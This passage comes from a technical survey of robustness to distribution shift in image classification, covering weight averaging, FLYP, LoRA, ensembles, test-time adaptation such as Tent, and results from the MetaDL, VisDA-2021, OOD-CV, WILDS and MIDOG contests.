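3. Average each weight with its saved value. A weight that went from 0.20 to 0.60 becomes 0.40 if α = 0.5, and 0.30 if α = 0.25.

The result is a single network, so prediction takes no longer than before. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Choosing α with the test labels would have raised average accuracy on the shifted test sets only from 76.9% to 77.4%.

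Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is easiest to understand when only the last layer is fine-tuned, because it then gives the same result as averaging the two models' outputs. Suppose the original model gives a sketch of a cat a score of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", while the fine-tuned model gives it 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the answer is "cat". This matches the original model's answer because its scores are further apart. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model was usually more confident under distribution shift, while the fine-tuned model was usually more confident on ImageNet.

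There is no such guarantee when all layers are fine-tuned. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights typically produces a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging seems to work here because one network started from the other and they remain close enough that the networks between them are also accurate, but this has only been observed, not proven.

On WILDS, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights with α = 0.5 improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 6.2 points for new camera traps and 3.5 for satellite images, and lowered in-distribution performance by at most 0.3 points. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that averaging did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning in either task. They used a smaller CLIP model and chose α by in-distribution validation, which favours the fine-tuned weights. An entrant should therefore set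 α in advance or choose it on a separate held-out domain.

Some pretrained networks have no text encoder to supply a head. For these networks, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trains a last layer, then averages the resulting weights with the weights after LP-FT. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late checkpoints of a language model, though its aim is to keep the model's answers to maths problems varied.

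### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP replaces the contrastive loss with a standard classification loss and usually leaves the text encoder unchanged. Finetune like you pretrain (FLYP) continues with the original loss:

1. Turn each label into a caption, such as "a photo of an ocelot".
2. Compare every image in the batch with every caption, and compute the contrastive loss given above.
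3. Update both the image encoder and the text encoder.
4. Classify new images by the closest caption, as in zero-shot classification.

Goyal and colleagues compared the methods on a medium-sized CLIP model. The camera-trap scores are macro F1, and the satellite scores are accuracy in the worst region.

| Method | ImageNet, mean of five shifted sets | New camera traps | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
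| No fine-tuning | 58.7% | 11.0% | 18.7% |
| Training only the last layer | 57.2% | 31.1% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 54.8% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| LP-FT | 60.5% | 34.7% | 40.4% |
| FLYP | 60.2% | 35.6% | 41.3% |
| FLYP with weight averaging | 63.2% | 37.1% | not reported |

FLYP beats ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 4.2 points across the seven test sets, but most of that gain comes from ImageNet. On the camera traps the gain is 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs. FLYP and LP-FT score about the same without weight averaging, but with it FLYP leads by 1.4 points on both ImageNet and the camera traps.

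It isn't clear why the pretraining loss helps. A batch often contains several images of the same class, such as ocelots, and the loss then pushes each image away from the captions of the others. When Goyal and colleagues removed the terms that do this on a tumour-detection task, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, even though pushing an image away from a caption that fits it looks like a flaw.

FLYP and averaging reached 46.0% on the camera traps with a larger CLIP model and higher-resolution images. This was 2.7 points above the best entry on the WILDS leaderboard, which averaged more than 70 fine-tuned models but used a slightly different network. Moving from the medium-sized model to the larger one added almost nine points, far more than any choice of fine-tuning method did.

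### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how fine-tuning can change the network. Take a layer whose weights form a matrix $W_0$ with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small.

1. Freeze $W_0$, fill A with small random numbers and fill B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the network starts out unchanged.
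2. Train only A and B, along with any new head.
3. Add BA to $W_0$, so that the finished network is no larger than the original.

For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and r = 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This saves memory and lets an entrant store several adaptations of one large model in little space. Weight averaging is also easy, since averaging $W_0$ and W with coefficient α gives $W_0+\alpha BA$.

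LoRA restricts weight updates to be low-rank but doesn't limit their size, so it can still damage robustness. As in full fine-tuning, a new randomly initialised head can distort the pretrained features, so training the head first is a sensible precaution.

In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They included two related methods that train few weights. CoOp learns the wording around the class name as a set of vectors, and CLIP-Adapter adds a small trainable module. These two did best on the datasets least like ImageNet, but gained only about one or two points. Every method that updated the whole network did worse on those datasets than CLIP without fine-tuning.

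### The Cross-Domain MetaDL Challenge

*NeurIPS’22 Cross-Domain MetaDL Challenge* describes the design and results of a 2022 competition that measured the value of pretraining by running separate leagues. Entrants in one league could start from pretrained networks, while those in the other had to start from random weights.

The contest required systems to learn new image categories from few examples. Each task had 2 to 20 categories, with 1 to 20 labelled images of each, and the system had to classify 20 more images per category. The tasks came from 30 datasets in ten domains, including animals, plants, vehicles, satellite images, microscopy and printed characters. The organisers divided the datasets into three sets, each with one dataset per domain.

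During the feedback phase, the platform trained each submitted system on the first set and tested it on the second. For the final ranking, it trained each team's last submission, unchanged, on the first two sets and tested it on 6,000 tasks from the third. Each system had nine hours on one GPU. The organisers ran each one three times with different random seeds and used the lowest score.

Guessing is easier with 2 categories than with 20, so the score adjusts for it. With N categories and a mean accuracy per category of a, the normalised accuracy is:

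$$\frac{a-1/N}{1-1/N}$$

Guessing scores zero on average. An accuracy of 60% with five categories becomes (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 50%.

Only four of the 47 teams beat the organisers' baseline and reached the final phase. The last row of the table shows Prototypical Networks, one of the organisers' simpler baselines, which assigns an image to the category with the nearest average feature vector.

| System | Pretrained league | Random-weights league |
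|---|---|---|
| MetaBeyond | 69.9% | did not enter |
| EmmanuelPintelas | 68.2% | did not enter |
| CDML | 64.6% | 26.5% |
| metaCD2 | 56.6% | 28.3% |
| Prototypical Networks | 40.9% | 29.0% |

The winning scores in the two leagues differ by almost 42 points, but they came from different teams. The two teams that entered both leagues scored 38 and 28 points higher with pretraining, and the simple baseline gained 12. The benefit of pretraining therefore depended on how well a system used the pretrained network.

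The organisers also removed pretraining from each leading system, which lowered accuracy by 41 to 49 points. This drop probably overstates the value of pretraining, since the teams had designed those systems around pretrained weights. metaCD2 scored 16.1% without pretraining, but its entry in the random-weights league scored 28.3%. Even so, augmentation, adaptation and other refinements together added at most five points to any of the pretrained systems.

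Doubling the time limit barely helped the systems that started from random weights. The organisers suggest that the contest's data were too few or too uniform. The final phase had 112,280 training images, about an eleventh of the number in ImageNet.

With Prototypical Networks, a pretrained ResNet-18 scored 43.5% without fine-tuning on the contest's training sets. Fine-tuning all its layers on those sets reduced the score to 40.9%, while fine-tuning only the last of its nine blocks increased it to 44.9%. This fits the finding that extensive fine-tuning can damage good features.

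The challenge provides less direct evidence about generalisation to unfamiliar domains, because the test datasets were new but their ten domains also occurred in training. Every test task also came with a few labelled examples.

### Where pretraining helps less

The benefit of pretraining in the MetaDL Challenge varied greatly between domains. On large animals, the best score was 96.6% with pretraining and 30.7% without. On microscope images, it was 18.9% with pretraining and 11.4% without. Similarity to the pretraining data doesn't fully explain these differences. ImageNet has many animals and little microscopy, but pretraining also raised the best score on printed characters from 8.4% to 86.5%, even though they don't resemble ImageNet photographs. Entrants therefore have to test a pretrained network on the task rather than judge by appearance.

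A large model used without fine-tuning can perform poorly on specialist data. Without fine-tuning, CLIP scored 11.0% on the camera traps and 18.7% on the satellite images, while Koh and colleagues reached 31.0% and 32.3% with much smaller networks trained for each task. After fine-tuning, CLIP scored higher than those networks.

Knowing the shift can also help about as much as broader pretraining. The augmentation that pastes animals onto plausible new backgrounds reached 36.5% on the camera-trap data, close to the 37.1% of the medium-sized CLIP model with FLYP and averaging.

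Domain generalisation methods don't always improve a pretrained model. Son and colleagues found that CLIP performed worse after domain-adversarial training (DANN) than after plain fine-tuning. They suggest that DANN destroys useful knowledge from pretraining. Their own method, CLIP-DCA, keeps information about style in the encoders and tries to exclude it only from the final classification.

CLIP-DCA's developers then compared it with other methods on a version of CLIP that they had trained to lose much of its ability to recognise the styles in DomainNet. With the same additional captioned images, plain fine-tuning averaged 49.0% over the 33 datasets, DANN 47.5% and CLIP-DCA 52.1%. The three-point gain over plain fine-tuning suggests that a specialised method can add something to pretraining, but the developers were testing their own method and used only one small CLIP model.

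In the same experiment, WiSE-FT scored 43.0% on ImageNet-R, below the altered model's 52.7% before fine-tuning. Averaging with the original weights may help little when those weights don't handle the new domain well. However, altering CLIP had also lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the altered model only roughly approximates one that never saw such styles.

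Computing resources are the remaining limit. Few entrants have enough to pretrain a model like CLIP, so they depend on models that others release. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning but not for prediction, and a large network may exceed a contest's time limit. In the MetaDL Challenge, MetaBeyond's system ran out of time when the team added its adaptation modules. It finished within the nine-hour limit only after the team switched part of the computation to lower numerical precision.

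## Combining models and adapting to unlabelled test data

Most teams finish a contest with several trained networks, which they can combine instead of choosing one. If the rules allow access to the test inputs, teams can also continue training on those inputs without labels. Both steps work on models that are already trained, so a team can add them to any of the earlier methods.

### Why averaging helps

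Suppose K models predict the temperature somewhere, and model k is wrong by $e_k$ degrees. All the models share an average error b. Around it, each model's error varies with variance v, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of the averaged prediction is then:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k\Big)^2\Big]=b^2+v\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)$$

With b = 1, v = 4 and ρ = 0.25, the expected squared error is 5 for one model and 2.75 for the average of four. Adding more models cannot bring the error below 2, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between models.

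The same holds for classification. If three models each classify about 70% of images correctly and err independently, a majority vote is correct on about 78%, but it stays at about 70% if they all err on the same images. On a group of images where each model is correct only 40% of the time and errors are independent, voting lowers accuracy to 35%.

Averaging models' predictions can help more under a distribution shift than without one, because models trained from different random starts tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, where the training data don't determine the answers. Averaging doesn't correct a shortcut that all the models have learned. On Colored MNIST, averaging a hundred networks that all classify by colour is no more accurate than using one of them.

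### Averaging predictions

A prediction ensemble averages the class probabilities from several networks. Mixing different types of network should make their errors less alike. Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) found in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* that contest entries with more types of network tended to score higher. They suggest that a mixture covers a wider range of built-in assumptions about images. But teams that build large ensembles may also put more work into the rest of their entries, and those contests had no deliberate shift between the training and test data.

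Test-time augmentation needs only one network. The entrant crops or flips each test image in several ways and averages the predictions, which reduces errors that depend on the exact framing.

Combining models or using test-time augmentation usually improves accuracy only slightly and requires much more computation. In the NICO Challenge, test-time augmentation and averaging networks each added less than two points to the winning entry in the first track. In the 2022 OOD-CV Challenge, Guo and colleagues gained 0.6 points by averaging over ten crops of each image. In the final phase they combined four networks and scored 87.0%, compared with 86.3% for the best of the four. Running four networks on ten crops requires 40 predictions per image, which raised the computation from 22 billion operations to 880 billion.

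They reduced this by using one network's prediction alone when its uncertainty was below two thirds of the mean uncertainty over the whole test set. Even this form of model averaging therefore required the test inputs in advance.

### Averaging weights

Weight averaging produces a single network, so prediction costs no more than before. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes snapshots of one network late in its training. If $\omega_t$ stands for all the weights after step t, and the snapshots start at step m and come every c steps, the final weights are, in the notation of *SelfReg* (2021):

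$$\omega_{\text{swa}}=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\omega_{m+ic}$$

*SWAD* (2021) proposes a version of weight averaging for domain generalisation that takes snapshots much more often during training, and reports that it works better than ordinary training. Entrants normally fine-tune with many settings and keep only the model with the best validation score. *Model soups* (2022) found that averaging the weights of these fine-tuned models often gives a better model. WiSE-FT, which made fine-tuned CLIP models more accurate on shifted versions of ImageNet, also averages weights.

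One explanation for why weight averaging helps is that it approximates a prediction ensemble. When networks have similar weights, the network with the averaged weights gives nearly the average of their outputs. *SWAD* offers another explanation based on flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from the minimum. Suppose the loss near the minimum is $a(w-w_0)^2$ and the distribution shift moves the best weight by 0.3. The loss then rises by 0.9 if a = 10, but by only 0.09 if a = 1. Averaging snapshots from around a minimum tends to give weights in a flatter region.

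*SelfReg* goes too far in treating it as known that flatter minima guarantee better generalisation. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes how flat the minimum is without changing any predictions. The paper is more careful in how it uses SWA. It tests SWA as an optional addition and leaves it out of the DomainBed comparison, because weight averaging would give a method an unfair advantage over methods without it.

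### Pseudo-labelling and self-training

The simplest way to learn from unlabelled images is to let the model label them. A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used as a training label:

1. Train a model on the labelled data.
2. Predict a label for every unlabelled image.
3. Keep the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold τ, such as 95%.
4. Train on the labelled images and these pseudo-labelled ones together.
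5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

With n labelled examples $(x_i,y_i)$, m unlabelled images $u_j$ and their pseudo-labels $\hat y_j$, step 4 minimises:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j:\,\mathrm{conf}(u_j)\ge\tau}\ell\big(f(u_j),\hat y_j\big)$$

Suppose a model labels 100 similar night photographs of hyenas, 60 as hyenas and 40 as wild dogs. If it then trains on all these labels, it will tend to give similar photographs the majority label, and accuracy on this group will rise towards 100%. If it had labelled 60 of them as wild dogs, the same process would push accuracy towards zero. A confidence threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which can easily stop being true under a distribution shift.

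*FixMatch* and *Noisy Student* both add augmentation. They predict the label from a mildly altered image and train the network to give the same answer on a strongly altered copy. FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels with every batch, from the start of training. Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" to completion on the labelled data and uses it to label the new images. It then trains a "student" on everything and uses that student as the next teacher.

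### Entropy minimisation and Tent

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. With probabilities $p_y$ for the classes, it is:

$$H=-\sum_y p_y\ln p_y$$

Entropy minimisation trains the network to make more confident predictions on unlabelled images, in the hope that this moves the boundary between classes away from dense groups of images. More confident predictions have lower entropy. For example, a prediction of 50% for each of two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33.

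Tent, a well-known method of this kind, works while the model is predicting and needs no training data. It changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature h using the batch mean μ and standard deviation s, then apply two learned numbers, γ and β:

$$h'=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{s}+\beta$$

For each batch of test images, Tent does the following:

1. Compute μ and s from the test batch, replacing the values stored during training.
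2. Predict the labels and calculate their average entropy.
3. Adjust γ and β slightly to reduce that entropy, leaving all other weights unchanged.
4. Use the adjusted network for the next batch.

If a brightness feature had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in training, normalising with those statistics turns a value of 50 into −2.5. In a dim test batch with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, normalising with the batch's own statistics turns the same value into +1, so the later layers receive numbers in their usual range. But if every photograph in the batch shows an ocelot, step 1 also removes the features that ocelots have in common.

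Reducing entropy reinforces mistakes too. With two classes, let p be the probability of one class and $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. The gradient is:

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy raises z when z is positive and lowers z when z is negative, so each image makes the network more confident in its current answer. A network that gives every image the same label with full confidence has zero entropy.

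*2nd Place Solution for VisDA 2021 Challenge* (Liao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with OVANet, the adaptation method it builds on. OVANet has a yes-or-no classifier for each category and minimises their average entropy. This entropy is low when every classifier is confident, even if they all output "no", so the network could become more confident that an image was unknown without getting better at classifying images from known categories.

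### VisDA-2021

The 2021 Visual Domain Adaptation competition tested both skills. Teams had labelled ImageNet photographs and had to adapt to unlabelled images from other collections, as Bashkirova, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), in *VisDA-2021 Competition*, explain:

| Collection | What changes | Categories shared with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Pose, background and viewpoint | 113 of its 313 |
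| ImageNet-R | Artistic style and texture | 200, so 800 ImageNet categories are missing |
| ImageNet-C | Image quality, with 15 kinds of corruption | All 1,000 |
| ImageNet-O | Only new categories, which ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence | None |

The test set mixed these collections and added corruptions that the organisers kept secret. Teams did not know which categories were missing or new, a setting known as universal domain adaptation. They could tune their systems on labelled validation images from the same four collections, so the shifts were familiar apart from the secret corruptions.

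Teams submitted a category and a novelty score for every test image. The organisers measured accuracy only on images of known categories, and used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well the novelty score separated new categories from known ones. They ranked teams on each measure and averaged the two ranks, using accuracy to break ties.

The VisDA-21 rules, sent in a message to participants, allowed training on the unlabelled test images but banned other external data. They limited models to 100 million parameters and counted each further pass through a network as more parameters, so an ensemble that used two passes through a network of 50 million parameters was at the limit. The aim was to reward better adaptation over bigger networks.

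The top five of the 24 entries had these scores, with and without adaptation:

| Team | Accuracy, adapted | AUROC, adapted | Accuracy, not adapted | AUROC, not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babychick | 56.3% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 69.8% |
| liaohaojin | 48.6% | 70.7% | 41.3% | 64.5% |
| chamorajg | 48.5% | 76.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| DXM-DI-AI-CV-TEAM | 48.6% | 68.3% | 25.7% | 62.4% |
| fomenxiaoseng | 45.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% | 60.4% |

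The winner's scores are the same in both settings because the winning model never trained on the test images. In *Pre-Training Transformers for Domain Adaptation*, Tayyab and Chua trained BEiT, an image transformer, by hiding 40% of the patches in each ImageNet photograph and having it reconstruct them, then fine-tuned it on the labels. They also made an extra "unknown" class from scrambled and corrupted ImageNet photographs.

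Tayyab and Chua's unadapted BEiT network was more accurate than the other teams' adapted networks, but three of the other four entries were better at recognising new categories. Nobody tried adapting BEiT itself. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than Tayyab and Chua's conclusion that BEiT outperforms current domain adaptation techniques.

The gains from adaptation in the other rows are hard to interpret because teams had little reason to submit a good unadapted model. chamorajg's scores of 0.1% and 50.0% are what random guessing would give. The liaohaojin entry, by Liao and colleagues, is the best documented. Adaptation raised its accuracy by 7.3 points and its AUROC by 6.2. A later version of their report ranks it third instead of second.

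Their results on the validation images show where the improvement came from:

| System after each change | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OVANet with a ResNet-152 and RandAugment | 38.3% | 57.1% |
| VOLO, an image transformer, instead of ResNet-152 | 50.3% | 66.6% |
| Labels for parts of each image, and more yes-or-no classifiers trained per step | 53.3% | 67.7% |
| A domain discriminator, as in DANN | 60.3% | 58.6% |
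| More training, without the discriminator | 60.2% | 71.8% |
| Averaging over five crops | 60.5% | 74.5% |

Replacing the network added 12 points of accuracy, more than any other change. Both documented entries used transformers with about 86 million parameters, close to the size limit, and trained them mainly on ImageNet. Even under this limit, the choice of network mattered more than the method of adaptation.

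The discriminator, which pushes the network to make ImageNet and test images look alike, raised accuracy by seven points but lowered AUROC by nine. It probably also made images of new categories resemble known ones. Removing it for a second stage of training kept the accuracy and more than restored the AUROC. Five crops through VOLO would count as 430 million parameters under a literal reading of the rule on repeated passes, and Liao and colleagues don't explain how their entry met the limit.

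### The OOD-CV Challenge

The image classification track of the 2022 OOD-CV Challenge tested ten kinds of object under unusual shape, pose, context, texture, occlusion or weather. Guo and colleagues won it with a system trained first on the labelled training images and then, without them, on the unlabelled test images.

In the first stage, they fine-tuned Swin V2, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with heavy augmentation aimed at the announced shifts. They pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds, pasted unrelated things over the objects to imitate occlusion, and simulated rain, snow, fog and sunshine.

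In the second stage they treated the finished classifier as a careless annotator. It labelled the test images, and they trained on those labels with DivideMix, a method for learning from partly wrong labels:

1. Label every test image with the first-stage model.
2. Train two copies of the network with different random seeds or settings.
3. In each pass through the data, estimate from each image's loss how likely its label is to be right. Trust the label if that probability is above 80%, and discard the others.
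4. Correct the trusted labels, and guess new ones for the remaining images, using the networks' predictions on mildly altered copies.
5. Blend images from both groups with mixup and train on strongly altered versions.
6. Replace the starting labels with new predictions every three passes.

Step 3 assumes that wrong labels have higher losses, because networks learn consistent patterns before they memorise exceptions. Using two networks helps because each can catch some of the other's errors. But if the first-stage model labels nearly every oddly shaped car as a boat, that mistake is a consistent pattern too. Both networks will learn it, the loss will be low, and the method will treat the wrong labels as correct.

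These are the results from the first phase of the contest, with two of the six unusual conditions shown separately:

| System | Ordinary images | Unusual context | Occlusion | Mean of the six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin V2 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 83.6% | 89.2% |
| With AutoAugment and CutMix | 90.9% | 88.7% | 86.3% | 90.1% |
| With pasted objects and simulated weather | 90.8% | 89.3% | 91.7% | 91.2% |
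| After training on the test images | 87.1% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| With ten crops | 87.1% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 94.8% |

Training on the unlabelled test images removed a third of the errors under unusual conditions. It helped most with unusual context, where the pasted backgrounds had hardly helped. Augmentation helped more with occlusion, because pasting things over the objects closely imitated the test images.

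Adaptation also raised the error rate on ordinary images from 9.2% to 12.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the test set, which contained more unusual images than ordinary ones. The second stage used no labelled training images, which might have preserved the model's accuracy on ordinary images. Similarly, a model trained on images from old scanners could become less accurate on those scanners after adapting to a hospital where most scanners are new.

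In the second phase, the winning ensemble averaged 87.0% over the six conditions, nearly eight percentage points below the best first-phase result. Its accuracy on unusual textures was only 77.5%, compared with 97.4% in the first phase. Guo and colleagues don't report how an unadapted model performed on the second-phase images, so it's unclear how much adaptation affected the final ranking. Results also varied between runs, with two networks that differed only in their random seed scoring 85.4% and 90.2% on ordinary images.

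### WILDS 2.0

The two contests involve photographs of everyday objects, for which researchers have spent years developing augmentations and adaptation methods. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested whether such methods also work on the more varied shifts in WILDS. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets and ran more than 600 experiments, choosing all settings using the labelled validation domains.

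Besides the self-training methods, they tested CORAL and DANN, which they used to match features between the labelled and unlabelled data. They also tested SwAV, which pretrains a network on unlabelled images by assigning altered copies of an image to the same cluster. A dash means they didn't run the method on that dataset, often because it doesn't suit the task.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV |
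|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, accuracy | 82.0% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 67.7% | 71.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Land use, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 33.7% | 32.1% | 37.8% | 36.3% |
| Camera traps, macro F1 | 32.2% | 27.9% | 31.9% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 29.0% |
| Wealth from satellite images, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads, accuracy | 50.5% | – | – | 42.7% | – | 49.3% | – |
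| Molecules, average precision | 28.3% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 19.7% | – | 27.5% | – |
| Online comments, accuracy on the worst group | 66.6% | – | – | 66.9% | – | – | – |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 52.3% | – | – | – |

Ordinary training is stronger here than in the first WILDS study because it includes image augmentation and, for the comments, balanced classes. On the tissue slides, augmentation alone raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. Only Noisy Student and SwAV clearly improved on ordinary training, and only on the slides and the land-use images. Continuing to pretrain a language model on unlabelled text didn't help with the comments or reviews.

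Faulty implementations probably don't explain these results, because all the methods except CORAL beat ordinary training on a standard test of adapting from photographs to sketches. FixMatch did very well on that test but lost 11 points on the slides, so success on changes of image style does not reliably predict success on other shifts.

Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the timing of the pseudo-labels explains the difference between FixMatch and Noisy Student. FixMatch starts training on its own pseudo-labels while the network is still poor, whereas Noisy Student uses labels from a fully trained teacher. This explanation is consistent with how self-training amplifies early mistakes, although the study didn't vary the timing on its own. Guo and colleagues also started from a finished model and updated the labels only every few passes.

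The failures elsewhere have several possible causes. Noisy Student, FixMatch and SwAV depend on augmentations that preserve the label, which are scarce for text and molecules. Pseudo-labels with a confidence threshold can't be directly applied to predicting a number such as wealth. The unlabelled camera-trap pictures came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them test cameras, so the methods couldn't adapt to the test backgrounds.

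The unlabelled images contained enough information to do much better. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on these images with their true labels, the score rose to 58.7% on land use and 44.0% on the camera traps. The best methods without those labels achieved only an eighth of that gain on land use and none of it on the camera traps.

### When the gains count as generalisation

Averaging models' predictions or weights normally uses no data from the test domain, so any gain counts as OOD generalisation and should be available from the first image at a new site. The same is true of the method that won VisDA-2021, even though that contest was about adaptation.

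Adaptation helps only users who have unlabelled data from the new site and can retrain there. It also matters whether the model adapted to the same images it was scored on. In WILDS 2.0, the unlabelled slides from the test hospital are separate from the scored ones, so SwAV's 91.4% is evidence of how well it would do on future slides from that hospital. In the OOD-CV Challenge, the winning model trained on the images it was scored on, so some of its gain might not carry over to new photographs with the same kinds of unusual context. An organiser could measure this by adapting the model to half of the test images and scoring it on the other half.

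Tent falls in between, since it can start without a stored collection of test images. But its prediction for one patient depends on the other patients in the batch and on everything it processed before. To measure how much Tent helps at a new site, an organiser has to fix the order and size of the batches and include the early ones in the score.

Even where adaptation works, augmentation designed for a known shift may work about as well. On the tissue slides, stain-colour augmentation reached 90.5% without any images from the test hospital, about one point less than SwAV. It also produces one model for all hospitals, whereas a hospital that adapts its own model has to check the result. That check requires some labelled images from the hospital, because entropy and agreement with pseudo-labels can both improve while accuracy falls.

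## Competition results in medicine and the sciences

Contests in medicine and the sciences test models on shifts that practitioners face, such as a new scanner or an unfamiliar tumour type. They usually have less data than contests on everyday photographs, and experts may disagree about the right labels. MIDOG (Mitosis Domain Generalization), a series of contests on finding dividing cells in tumour tissue, is especially well documented because its organisers published detailed results for all three editions.

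Pathologists count dividing cells, known as mitotic figures, in a small area of a tumour, because a high count usually means a more aggressive cancer. Other cells, such as dying ones, can look very similar. Counting too many can lead to treatment that is too harsh, and counting too few to treatment that is too mild, so MIDOG ranks detectors by F1, which penalises both errors. The organisers add up the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) over all images before they calculate it:

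$$F_1=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}$$

Images with many dividing cells count for more than images with few. A detection is correct if it lies within 7.5 micrometres of a labelled dividing cell, about the size of a cell nucleus.

### New scanners in 2021

The first edition used tissue from 300 breast cancer patients at one Dutch hospital, as Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images*. The organisers assigned the patients to scanners at random, so the scanner was the main systematic difference between domains. Entrants received labelled images from scanners A, B and C and unlabelled images from scanner D. They submitted code, which the organisers ran on 80 hidden cases, with 20 from each of scanners A and D and two new scanners, E and F.

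The organisers' own reference model used domain-adversarial training, the technique behind DANN, to make its features alike across scanners. Only four of the 12 entries in the published comparison beat it:

| System | All cases | A (labelled in training) | D (unlabelled in training) | E (new) | F (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical | 0.748 | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.781 | 0.634 |
| TIA Centre | 0.747 | 0.837 | 0.677 | 0.808 | 0.667 |
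| Tribvn Healthcare | 0.736 | 0.848 | 0.631 | 0.795 | 0.557 |
| CGV | 0.724 | 0.829 | 0.643 | 0.675 | 0.557 |
| Reference model | 0.718 | 0.791 | 0.708 | 0.718 | 0.593 |
| Same network without adversarial training | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.700 | 0.657 | 0.606 |

AI medical won with a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel. It varied the images' colours by mixing the low-frequency Fourier components of different images. Aubreville and colleagues say its entry generalised best, because it was the most consistent across the four scanners, but the TIA Centre did better on both new scanners. AI medical made up the difference on scanner D, having trained on unlabelled images from that scanner, which the TIA Centre had not used. Its narrow win therefore came partly from domain adaptation, although Tribvn Healthcare and CGV also used those images and did poorly on D.

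The reference model's lead of two points over the plain network is weak evidence for adversarial training. Its largest gain was on scanner A, which had labelled training images, and it did slightly worse than the plain network on scanner F. With only 20 cases per scanner, even the ten-point difference on A may be due to chance, since the two models' 95% intervals overlap (0.673–0.818 and 0.650–0.812). Two entrants also used adversarial training and scored only 0.701 and 0.671.

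After the contest, the organisers took a majority vote of the reference model and the four entries that had beaten it. The vote scored 0.773, higher than any single system, but it had a small unfair advantage because the organisers had chosen the five systems by their test scores. Its lead was clearest on scanner D, but at least one single entry did better on each of the new scanners.

### New tumours and species in 2022

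The second edition added tumour types, animal species and laboratories. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023) describes a training set of 405 cases from six domains, one of them unlabelled, and a test set of 100 cases from ten domains. Nine teams reached the final. The TIA Centre won with an F1 of 0.764, and TCS Research was second with 0.757.

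The organisers also ran their 2021 reference model again, unchanged. They trained a second domain-adversarial model on the 2022 data, this time with altered stain colours as well. The table gives F1 for each tumour type:

| Tumour | Laboratory | 2021 reference model | Model trained on 2022 data | TIA Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human melanoma | Utrecht | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Human colon cancer | Utrecht | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
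| Human bladder cancer | Erlangen | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Human astrocytoma (brain) | Erlangen | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Human meningioma (brain lining) | Erlangen | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Canine mast cell tumour | Berlin | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Canine breast cancer | Vienna | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Canine haemangiosarcoma (blood vessels) | Vienna | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Feline soft tissue sarcoma | Vienna | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
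| Feline lymphoma | Vienna | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| All ten | | 0.513 | 0.714 | 0.764 |

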